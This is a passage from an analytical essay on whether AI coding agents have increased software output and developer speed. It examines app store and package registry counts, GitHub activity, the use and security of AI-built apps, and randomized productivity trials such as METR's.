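An editor at MacStories, a site that reviews Apple software, distrusts the tracking firms but also sees a surge in new apps, based on the pitches the site receives. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) describes a flood of pitches that began in late 2025 and sped up in 2026, from experienced developers as well as first-timers. TechSpot, however, attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. If TechSpot is right, the app counts are better evidence of who can now make an app than of how much faster professionals work.

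### New packages on four registries

Malo and colleagues counted the new packages that appeared each month on PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems (for the language Ruby) and Packagist (for PHP). On PyPI, average yearly growth was 26 percent before ChatGPT, 1 percent between December 2022 and January 2025, and 23 percent from February 2025, when Claude Code appeared. On crates.io, it was 39, 19 and 123 percent in the same three periods.

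The size of the increase varies by registry. Rust developers are publishing new packages at a rate not seen before in the series. Growth in Python packages has only returned to roughly its rate before ChatGPT, so someone who looked at PyPI alone could still doubt that anything unusual was happening. Gallagher and Dimmendaal later noted that nearly twice as many packages appeared in March 2026 as in March 2025, which suggests that the 23 percent average hides a recent acceleration.

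Averages over fixed periods can mislead if a series was already changing direction, so Malo and colleagues also fitted a segmented regression. They took the logarithm of each monthly count, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. They then fitted a line that could jump and bend at two dates:

$$\log y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\underbrace{\beta_2+\beta_3(t-t_1)}_{\text{from December 2022}}+\underbrace{\beta_4+\beta_5(t-t_2)}_{\text{from February 2025}}+s_t+\varepsilon_t$$

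Here $y_t$ is the number of new packages in month $t$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two dates, $s_t$ adjusts for seasonal patterns and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. The coefficients $\beta_2$ and $\beta_4$ measure sudden jumps in the count, while $\beta_3$ and $\beta_5$ measure changes in its growth rate. If coding agents had made no difference and nothing else had changed, $\beta_5$ would be about zero.

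The researchers first filtered the counts to include fewer short-lived packages. A PyPI project had to have a second release within 90 days, a crate had to have more than one version, and a Ruby package had to still be on the registry when they collected the data. For Packagist, they had only net additions. The bends below are in log points per year, which are close to percentage points when the numbers are small. A bend of 17.9 log points multiplies yearly growth by $e^{0.179}$, or about 1.2, and a bend of 119.6 multiplies it by about 3.3.

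| Registry | Bend at December 2022 | Bend at February 2025 | Range when the second date moves | Best-fitting second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | −15.5 | +17.9 | +12.6 to +25.6 | August 2024 |
| crates.io | −19.3 | +119.6 | +82.0 to +177.6 | August 2025 |
| RubyGems | +10.4 | +84.9 | +66.1 to +92.3 | May 2025 |
| Packagist | −5.8 | +55.1 | +44.6 to +73.1 | August 2025 |

The sum of the two bends is the difference between growth now and growth before ChatGPT. PyPI's growth is only 2.4 log points higher, which is practically no change, while growth for the other three is between about 49 and 100 log points higher. RubyGems is perhaps the most surprising, because the number of new Ruby packages was shrinking by about 16 percent a year before ChatGPT and now more than doubles each year.

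The last two columns come from a test of the February date. The researchers moved the second break month by month from August 2024 to August 2025 and refitted the line each time. The bend stayed positive on every registry, so the upturn doesn't depend on choosing February. But the best date differs by registry. Supervised agents can't have caused an upturn on PyPI in August 2024, because they didn't exist yet. Three of the four best dates are also at the edge of the period tested, so the true best dates could be outside it.

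A model with one sharp bend also fits poorly if growth sped up gradually, as it would if a few developers at a time adopted agents and the agents kept improving. The fit then places the bend wherever the errors are smallest. So Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused the change. They list hiring, interest rates and the US tax treatment of software development as other possible causes. These don't easily explain why Rust packages took off and Python packages didn't, but agents alone don't explain it either. Rust's strict compiler may make it a good language for agents, and Rust programmers often split one program into many packages.

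Raw registry counts can be badly misleading when packages are later deleted. In the fitted model, the unscreened count for RubyGems falls by more than half at February 2025, while the screened count falls by about an eighth. This gap would appear if people had uploaded a large number of packages shortly before then and the registry or their owners later removed them, as often happens with spam. However, screening also excludes useful packages that their authors published once and never needed to update.

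### Pushes, commits and merged pull requests on GitHub

GitHub's annual report on its platform, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the 12 months to 30 September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests in that year. The totals generally include private repositories, so they help answer the objection that the new software is private, at least for code kept on GitHub.

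Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives 12.9 billion commits for the previous year, so commits rose by a factor of about 2.7. Pushes exceeded the totals for 2024 and 2025 combined. If pushes grew by a quarter in 2025, that implies growth of at least 80 percent.

Confusing pushes with commits, or combining figures from different GitHub reports, can produce absurd growth rates. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls the 986 million "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text. The company's recalculated figure for commits in the same year is 13 times as large, so the two totals evidently don't measure the same thing. Comparing the old 986 million with the new 34.3 billion would suggest that commits had risen 35-fold.

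The growth came mostly in the second half of the period. In August 2026 GitHub said that monthly commits had doubled in four months. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the traffic had caused an outage. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The company said activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but didn't attribute the rise to any single cause.

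Of the three totals, commits are the least reliable guide to how much software people make, because an agent may commit after every edit while a person may commit once at the end of an afternoon. Demirer and colleagues found no fall in lines per commit among people who adopted agents, but their data end in early February 2026, before most of this growth. Among repositories created during the year, those with an instruction file for coding agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub calls this a correlation. People who write such a file probably have more serious projects, though some of the gap may come from agents committing more often.

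A search will also find the same commits twice if it covers both a project and its mirror, which is a copy that someone keeps up to date with the original.

Counting pushes avoids part of this problem, because splitting a day's work into 20 commits doesn't create extra pushes if the developer still uploads them together. Malo and colleagues report that public pushes in the first quarter of 2026 were 80 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with average annual growth of 15 percent before that. Pushes grew in 99 percent of the 184 economies in the data. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* attributes fast growth in Syria to wider access after sanctions were relaxed, but a change like that can't explain growth nearly everywhere.

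New accounts could explain more of the rise. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in that quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. It already had over 180 million, so this was an increase of less than 8 percent, and four such quarters would add about 30 percent. That is well short of the 80 percent rise unless new users push far more often than existing ones, as some may if they start out with an agent that pushes for them.

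GitHub activity has also grown abruptly without AI. In the same update, pushes and pull requests sent across borders to public projects rose by 16 percent in a single quarter in early 2026, the second-fastest rise since 2020. The fastest was 21 percent in the second quarter of 2020, clearly because the pandemic was keeping people at home. There were no comparable restrictions in early 2026.

Merged pull requests are probably a better sign of useful work, because someone has to accept each one. They rose from 402 million to 1.3 billion in two years, while commits also more than tripled. Under Demirer and colleagues' bottleneck model, merged pull requests should lag behind commits if agents only write code. The similar growth fits better with agents also preparing pull requests, as they did for over 40 percent of those opened in September.

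However, the owner of a repository can merge an agent's pull request without reading it, and a hobbyist working alone often has no reason to read it. On the other hand, after a surge of contributions strained some open-source communities, GitHub let maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders or turn them off altogether, which will hold the count down.

### New repositories and Show HN posts

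A new repository is the closest thing on GitHub to a new program. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports over 121 million new repositories in 2025, for a total of 630 million, public and private. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new public repositories rose 67 percent in the latest 12 months compared with the previous 12. Creating a repository takes seconds, and many hold homework, experiments or nothing. But people made empty repositories before AI too, so the growth rate is more informative than the total.

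Show HN posts, in which Hacker News users present things they have made, require a little more commitment. They averaged 3,846 a month over the latest year, up from 823 in early 2022, and rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent of all stories on the site. Those figures imply that total stories grew by only about 20 percent, so the rise isn't just due to a busier site. However, nobody checks that the projects work, and a chatbot can also write the post.

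| Count | Period | Latest level | Growth | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New App Store apps | January to June 2026 | Almost 560,000 apps | About 100% in a year | Sensor Tower |
| New PyPI packages | From February 2025 | | 23% a year | Malo and colleagues |
| New crates.io packages | From February 2025 | | 123% a year | Malo and colleagues |
| Public pushes | January to March 2026 | | 80% in a year | GitHub |
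| Commits, public and private | Year to September 2026 | 34.3 billion | About 170% in a year | GitHub |
| Merged pull requests | Year to September 2026 | 1.3 billion | About 220% in two years | GitHub |
| New public repositories | Latest 12 months | | 67% in a year | Malo and colleagues |
| Show HN posts | Latest 12 months | 3,846 a month | 4.7 times early 2022 | Malo and colleagues |

### What a doubling does to the argument

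Premise 4 accurately described the data Judge had, but it is now false. Without it, the other three premises are consistent, and the volume version gives no reason to deny that AI makes software cheaper to build. Spam or a rule change might explain a rise in any single count, but Apple, the package registries, GitHub and Hacker News each set their own rules, so a lapse at one wouldn't raise the counts at the others. A weak job market that left programmers with spare time might raise them all, but Malo and colleagues found that US job postings for software developers have risen by 16 percent since January 2025.

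The counts reveal much less about how much cheaper software has become. Suppose the number of new apps $N$ depends on the cost of building one, $c$, as follows:

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}}=\left(\frac{c_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{new}}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people respond to a lower cost. If it is 1, the number of apps doubles when the cost halves. If it is 0.3, the cost has to fall tenfold for the number to double. A low value is plausible, because a developer who gets the code for free still has to think of an idea, design the screens, pass Apple's review and find users. The doubling on the App Store is therefore compatible with both modest and very large savings.

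A million apps in 2026 would be only slightly more than developers made in 2016, and perhaps no more on Appfigures' numbers, but conditions in 2016 were much more inviting. Appfigures describes an early rush that ended when categories became crowded and aspiring developers decided the odds were against them. App makers are now matching that output in a crowded market where downloads are barely growing, which is hard to explain unless making an app has become a lot easier.

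## Is the new software used?

People are downloading only slightly more apps from the App Store than before the surge in new releases. Sensor Tower estimates that downloads grew by 3 percent in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2 percent in the first half of 2026, when the number of new apps doubled (The Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?*, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). These totals include apps that have been popular for a decade, so they don't show how many people use the new ones.

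### New apps in their first three months

Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps separately on four marketplaces: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. For the two phone stores, they bought weekly snapshots of the whole catalogue from early 2020 to May 2026. Stores keep removing apps, so counting only those available today would miss many from earlier years and overstate recent growth. The researchers left out apps made by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

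They grouped the apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use in its first three months.

| Marketplace | New apps per month | Total use in first three months | Share that reached almost nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025, about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat | Under 10 ratings: from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 in spring 2026 | Roughly flat | Under 100 downloads: up slightly |
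| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 in spring 2026 | Falling, as it was before agents | Under 10 downloads: from 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | Not shown | Not shown |

Only the App Store's growth clearly fits the arrival of coding agents. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020, so its recovery is small by comparison. Growth in Chrome extensions picked up in 2024, before supervised agents existed. The researchers suggest that autocomplete may already have been enough to help developers write such simple programs faster. They also suggest that SourceForge's developers may use AI less than others.

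The flat totals mostly cover apps from 2025. An app needs three months of data to be included, so the last complete group came out in about February 2026. If Willison's date of November 2025 is right, the comparison includes few apps made after coding agents became reliable. It also misses most of the doubling in new App Store apps in the first half of 2026.

### What ratings and downloads miss

The researchers had to measure use differently on each store. Apple doesn't publish download counts, so for its store they used the number of ratings. Many people never rate the apps they use, and a change in how often apps ask for ratings could change the count even if use stayed the same.

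Google publishes download counts only in bands, such as 1,000 to 5,000, and the researchers mostly used the bottom of the band. An app with 1,100 downloads and one with 4,900 would usually both count as 1,000. Chrome reports how many people currently have an extension, so the researchers used the highest number reached so far to estimate total installs. If 400 people remove an extension while 400 others install it, the estimate doesn't change.

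Phillip Shoemaker, who led the App Store from 2009 to 2016, told the New York Times that many of the new apps were "stuff that somebody might use once". Such an app can have as many downloads as one that people rely on every day.

### Twice as many modest successes

Goedecke (2026), a software engineer at GitHub, looked at how many new programs found a reasonable number of users, rather than at total use, in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*. He compared new projects from 2022–24 with those from 2025–26 on about twenty marketplaces that publish installation counts or similar figures.

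Many of the marketplaces offer add-ons, plugins or game mods (player-made changes to existing games). He chose them partly because few of these projects are about AI, and a boom in tools for AI programmers would be weak evidence that AI helps solve people's ordinary problems.

NVDA, a program that reads the screen aloud for blind people, had a bit over twice as many new add-ons with more than 1,000 downloads, but the number with more than 10,000 didn't increase. HACS, a store of community plugins for home automation, had twice as many new plugins with more than 100 installs, but the number with more than 1,000 didn't increase. New Steam games with more than 100 reviews became about 60 percent more common than before 2024. Firefox and Chrome extensions, Nexus game mods, plugins for the note-taking app Obsidian and extensions for the 3D graphics program Blender showed the same pattern. Google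 Play, WordPress plugins and a few other marketplaces didn't.

Some of the growth came from changes to the marketplaces. Obsidian, for example, stopped requiring an administrator to review every new plugin, and the number of new plugins rose sharply as a result. Goedecke sometimes scaled his counts to allow for platform growth. This is sensible, but it could remove some of the effect he wanted to measure, because AI may have caused some of that growth.

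He also disclosed that he did all the research with the help of AI. He gave a lot of feedback on where and how to look, but says he wouldn't have collected or analysed this much data on his own. He published the data, so other people can check for mistakes. His employer sells coding agents, which is another reason for an independent check.

The comparison can't show which projects AI helped to make. Goedecke didn't try to use developers' own disclosures, because hobbyist communities often attack people who admit to using AI. His argument relies on the timing and size of the increase.

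The age of the projects could also affect the result. A plugin from 2022 may have had almost five years to attract users, while one from 2025 or 2026 has had less than two. If he counted all installs to date, the doubling in modest successes is more impressive than it looks. The lack of growth in big successes would then be less informative, since those may take longer to build an audience.

### Why the two findings don't conflict

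Goedecke estimates that, overall, the number of new projects grew about tenfold while the number of modest successes doubled. If so, a new project's chance of modest success fell by about four fifths. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become less likely to reach an audience, though the declines they measured were much smaller.

A smaller share of successes can still mean more successes. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings after three months fell from about 21 to 14 percent during 2025. By Sensor Tower's count, the number of new apps in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.84 times as high as a year earlier. Combining the two gives

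$$1.84\times\frac{0.14}{0.21}\approx 1.23$$

or about 23 percent more apps that reached at least 10 ratings. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that more new apps are finding some users even as a larger share find almost none.

Total use can stay flat even as the number of modestly successful apps grows, because a few hits account for so much of it. Suppose that one month's new apps include 10 hits with a million downloads each and 1,000 modest successes with 1,000 downloads each, for a total of 11 million downloads. If the number of modest successes doubles, the total rises to 12 million, an increase of 9 percent. If the number of hits also falls from 10 to 9, the total stays at 11 million.

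Both analyses cover the Chrome Web Store. One found that total early downloads of new extensions fell, while Goedecke found more extensions with a modest number of users. Neither found much growth in use on Google Play.

Demirer and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the new apps haven't benefited users through niche products or better matches to people's tastes. Flat totals do rule out a large increase in use from either. But their argument against better matching relies on the rising share of apps with almost no users, which would also rise if developers released many useless apps alongside a smaller number of useful ones.

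### Why there aren't more hits

A shortage of attention could explain much of this. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) suggests in *How Much More Software Do We Really Need?* that software as we know it may be a mature industry, like steelmaking. He had heard of only one good app among the many new ones, whereas in the early days of smartphones he heard about cool new ones every couple of weeks. He thinks any major improvements from AI may well come in new kinds of software rather than in a better Facebook or Amazon.

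According to a summary by the economist Brad DeLong, who republished part of the essay, Smith also argues that nearly everyone who might go online already does and has little spare attention, so new consumer software mostly takes users from older products.

Saturation explains the slow growth in total downloads better than it explains the weak performance of new apps. If new apps were much better than old ones, people could switch to them without spending more time on their phones, and new apps would make up a larger share of total use. Demirer and colleagues found no such increase. Switching can be difficult, though, especially when a person's friends or files are tied to an older app.

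Good new apps may also be hard to find. Glenn Fleishman reports in *Sorry, new developers, it's vibecodetown* (Six Colors, 2026) that he receives three to five emails a day promoting new Apple apps, and that a colleague receives dozens. Developers used to contact MacStories before releasing an app, but many new developers now do so only once it is on the store, perhaps because they leave publicity until the work is done. Search rankings and recommendations can feature only a limited number of apps, so average use per app would fall as more apps appeared, even if their quality stayed the same.

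App stores could promote a random selection of new apps to test whether new apps get little use because people don't find them. If the promoted apps kept their new users about as well as older apps do, difficulty finding them would be a large part of the problem. If most people deleted them within a week, the apps themselves would be the more likely cause.

AI may also contribute few good ideas, as Goedecke suggests. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, told the New York Times about two apps he built with AI. The first, a news reader, took seven weeks and had 1,300 downloads and about $500 in profit. The second, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and had 20,000 downloads and about $3,000 in profit. The idea seems to have mattered more than the time spent, although he may also have learned from the first app.

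Even before AI, some hit software was simple to program. Flappy Bird, a 2013 game in which players steer a bird between pipes, earned $50,000 a day at its peak. If the main obstacles to making a hit like that are the idea and the timing, easier coding would lead to many more attempts but not many more hits.

Goedecke gives a different explanation for established products such as Gmail and macOS. These products often already have all the visible features their makers want, existing features make it hard to add new ones, and many improvements are too subtle for most users to notice.

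The easiest explanation to check is that new programs need more time to gain users. Goedecke thinks some tools with a thousand users may need years to reach a hundred thousand. If he is right, programs from 2025 should start to produce more big successes in 2027 and 2028 than programs from earlier years did at the same age. A lack of growth in those years would count against his explanation, but three months is too short to test it.

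Poor quality remains a serious possible explanation for low use, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't separate it from slow discovery. They point out that when coding takes less effort, developers may take on projects they would once have considered not worth doing. The average new app would then get worse even if AI wrote every app as well as a professional could. Low use is therefore weak evidence about AI coding ability, and it helps to examine the code itself.

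### Security flaws in AI-built apps

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most systematic study of such code. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it with little human involvement. The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and Lovable and found 9,041 open-source applications that AI had started and in which at least 90 percent of the commits and 90 percent of the lines were marked as AI-written.

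The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took a little over eight days from first commit to last. About 96 percent were web applications, and 984 of those were running on the public internet. The researchers randomly chose 200 of the 984 for a security audit.

Four combinations of AI agents and security instructions examined each application. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws. An AI agent then tried to confirm each one. Two of the researchers checked the 1,287 that remained and counted the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

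They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91 percent, and rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. Applications with flaws had a median of six. One application had no code for checking passwords, only a comment about adding it later, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. A healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

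*AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) applies the nine-in-ten figure to all of the more than 9,000 applications, but the researchers audited only 200. A random sample of that size should come within about five percentage points of the figure for all 984. The figure is a less reliable guide to the other 8,000 or so, most of which nobody had put online.

The audit included no comparable applications written by people. Deng and colleagues list the security organisation OWASP's rates for each type of flaw, which are far lower, but warn against a direct comparison because the methods and software differ so much. Amateur developers working without AI might also leave serious flaws in most of their applications. The sample excludes projects in which a person rewrote a substantial part of the code, so it doesn't describe what professionals produce with AI.

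Careless instructions account for some of the flaws. The researchers found that asking for production-ready software and using a set-up with stronger security checks both reduced the number of flaws, but neither eliminated them. The AI agents that audited the applications also found many flaws that the makers had left in place, although later checks did not confirm 939 of the 2,125 flaws the agents suspected. Some makers could therefore have found serious problems by asking an agent to look for them.

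Other tests point to a limit in the models themselves, at least in older ones. Mawson describes a benchmark of 186 software tasks given to an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The agent's solutions worked as intended 57 percent of the time, but only 11.8 percent of them were secure. Adding security warnings to the instructions helped little.

Security flaws probably aren't the main reason most new apps have few users, because people usually can't see them before installing an app. They matter more when judging AI's coding ability from a successful launch, because an agent can write an app that works and attracts users but lacks protections a careful professional would consider part of the job.

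## Do randomized trials show that developers work faster?

A new app's popularity or security is weak evidence of how long it took to write. Randomized trials measure that time more directly, and their results range from 56 percent less time with AI to 19 percent more.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair. Suppose the developer of the note-taking app has 40 small jobs to do and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to use AI. Hard jobs, dull jobs and jobs that fall on a bad day should split about evenly between the two groups, so a large difference in average time probably comes from AI. If the developer chose instead, they might use AI mostly for the easy jobs, which would make it look faster than it is.

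Random assignment can't correct for tasks left out of a trial. The result describes the people who agreed to take part, the tasks they submitted and the tools they had at the time. Chance can also put more of the hard tasks in one group, especially in a small trial, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

### The autocomplete trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8 percent less time than those without. The trial took place in spring 2022 with 95 professional programmers, and the two groups were about equally likely to finish, according to *Dear Diary* (2024).

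If a tool cuts the time for a task by a share $s$, a developer can do $1/(1-s)$ times as many such tasks in an hour. A cut of 55.8 percent therefore lets a developer write 2.26 times as many small web servers, but few programmers mainly write such servers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, add that participants could see the tests their server had to pass, and that the AI had probably been trained on many similar programs. Three of the four researchers behind the Copilot trial worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the tool.

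In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues found a smaller gain of about 21 percent in a trial inside one company. Developers who spent more of the day coding seemed to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which looked at ordinary work. It combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers got access to AI autocomplete. Access increased the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 points. The plausible range is therefore roughly 6 to 46 percent, which is wide even with thousands of developers. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers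 analysed the data. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

Becker and colleagues distrust counts of completed tasks because a developer who splits one change into two pull requests completes more tasks without doing more work. Measuring how long tasks take avoids this problem.

Reviews of the wider literature don't settle on one number either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity across the studies they reviewed, and a typical study uses five. The literature review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly positive.

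### Sixteen developers in their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR timed developers on real tasks instead of ones designed for an experiment. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they already contributed to. They had worked on those projects for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and strict about which contributions they accepted.

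Each developer listed jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not use even autocomplete. Developers usually recorded their screens. They submitted a pull request, made the changes that reviewers asked for and reported their total hours. METR paid them $150 an hour.

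The developers defined each job before it was randomly assigned, so writing longer code or splitting the work afterwards couldn't make AI look better. Judge borrowed much of this design for his own six-week test.

The researchers then estimated AI's effect on time with a regression that adjusts for how hard each job was. Roughly,

$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta\,A_i+\gamma\log F_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad S=e^{\beta}-1$$

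Here $T_i$ is the time that job $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the forecast time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error term. $S$ is the percentage change in time due to AI. In the raw averages, jobs with AI took 34 percent longer, but by chance those jobs were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. After adjusting for this, they took 19 percent longer, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown could be trivial or severe.

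Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. By that estimate, a job that takes 100 minutes by hand would take about 80 minutes with AI, but the measured figure was 119. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom METR asked to predict the result were further off than the developers, expecting savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

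The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the hours the jobs took, both with AI and without. They could tell long jobs from short ones but were wrong about how AI affected the time they needed. This is a good reason to discount surveys in which developers report large gains from AI, including those that annoyed Judge.

### Why they slowed down

METR staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also spent slightly more of it doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code.

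Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The developers also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

The fifth cause, the developers' overconfidence in the tools, may be the most important, because nobody had to use AI. A developer who knew exactly when AI would help could have used it only then and been no slower than without it.

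Inexperience with Cursor and cheating don't seem to explain the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody showed clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. It is less clear whether developers used AI to do more than the task required. They wrote 47 percent more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, but those who said their tasks had grown in this way slowed down less than the others. The researchers treat all these comparisons as speculative, because splitting 16 people into groups leaves very few in each.

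Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort. That might explain part of the gap between perceived and measured speed, if half an hour of reading an agent's work seems shorter than half an hour of typing.

Marcus wrote in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* that the slowdown would be a serious blow to generative AI's main use if it proved general and replicable. But Becker and colleagues said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable AI to speed up even developers like those in the study. The 16 participants may also have been unusual, since people who already relied heavily on AI had less reason to join a study that would bar them from using it half the time.

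The trial is weaker evidence about how well AI can code than about how fast developers work with it. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution, but it left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. An AI can do most of a task without saving an expert any time if bringing the work up to the project's standard takes as long as doing the whole task by hand.

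### The repeat that developers avoided

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 repositories. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

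People have misreported these numbers in both directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had changed from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less.

METR itself considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

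METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People who would do a tedious job by hand for $150 may not do it for $50, so part of the reluctance came from the lower pay and isn't evidence that the tools had improved.

Other problems arose after randomization. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers tended to abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, and AI would look less useful than it was. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed with and without AI.

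Timing tasks had also become difficult. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does another task during the 40 minutes the agent is running. If the developer reports an hour for the first task and 40 minutes for the second, the reported times add up to 100 minutes, though only 60 passed. The first task is recorded as taking three times as much of the developer's time as it did.

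### How withheld tasks hide a gain

An example shows how large the bias from withheld tasks can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 50 percent of the time on five of them and 5 percent on the rest. With AI, the first five would take 25 hours and the others 47.5, for a total of 72.5 hours instead of 100, so the true saving is 27.5 percent.

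Now the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps most, because a coin flip might force them to spend 50 hours on work that AI could halve. The trial sees only the other five and reports a saving of 5 percent. Random assignment has worked perfectly on the tasks it received, and the answer is still less than a fifth of the truth. In general,

$$s_{\text{true}}=q\,s_{\text{withheld}}+(1-q)\,s_{\text{submitted}}$$

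where $q$ is the withheld share of the work, measured in hours by hand, and each $s$ is the share of time that AI saves. The same formula works for developers who refuse to join.

METR thinks a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which would make the bias smaller than in the example. If the new recruits held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time for it, their true time saving was about 13 percent instead of 4. That is still far below the tenfold improvements in Judge's survey figures.

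There is also some evidence that AI would not have halved the time needed for the withheld tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found a speed-up of 6 percent over the whole sample. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. Higher expectations did go with larger gains, but the gains were modest. If the same was true of the withheld tasks, and they made up half the work, a 12 percent saving on them would raise a reported 5 percent saving only to 8.5 percent. However, developers chose which tasks to withhold, so those tasks could still be very different from the ones they submitted.

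METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though its data were only "very weak evidence" for how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and credits recent models with "material acceleration". Much of the confidence comes from talking to participants, but METR's own first trial is the best reason not to trust what they say about their speed. Refusing to work without AI is stronger evidence than an opinion, since the developer loses money by refusing. But people may refuse because AI makes work more pleasant. Many participants in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although it seems to have slowed them down.

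### What METR has tried since

If developers won't work without AI, researchers need another way to find out how long the work would have taken. A METR researcher tried using a language model to estimate this from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR technical staff ran in January (METR, 2026). The model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. The researcher measured the time staff spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed something, then took the ratio of the two times.

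The staff appeared to finish this work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI, while the returning developers' 18 percent saving makes them only 1.22 times as fast. The two figures measure different things, because the transcripts include only tasks where people used Claude Code and expected it to help. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and sits in meetings for the other half does only 2.5 times as much overall.

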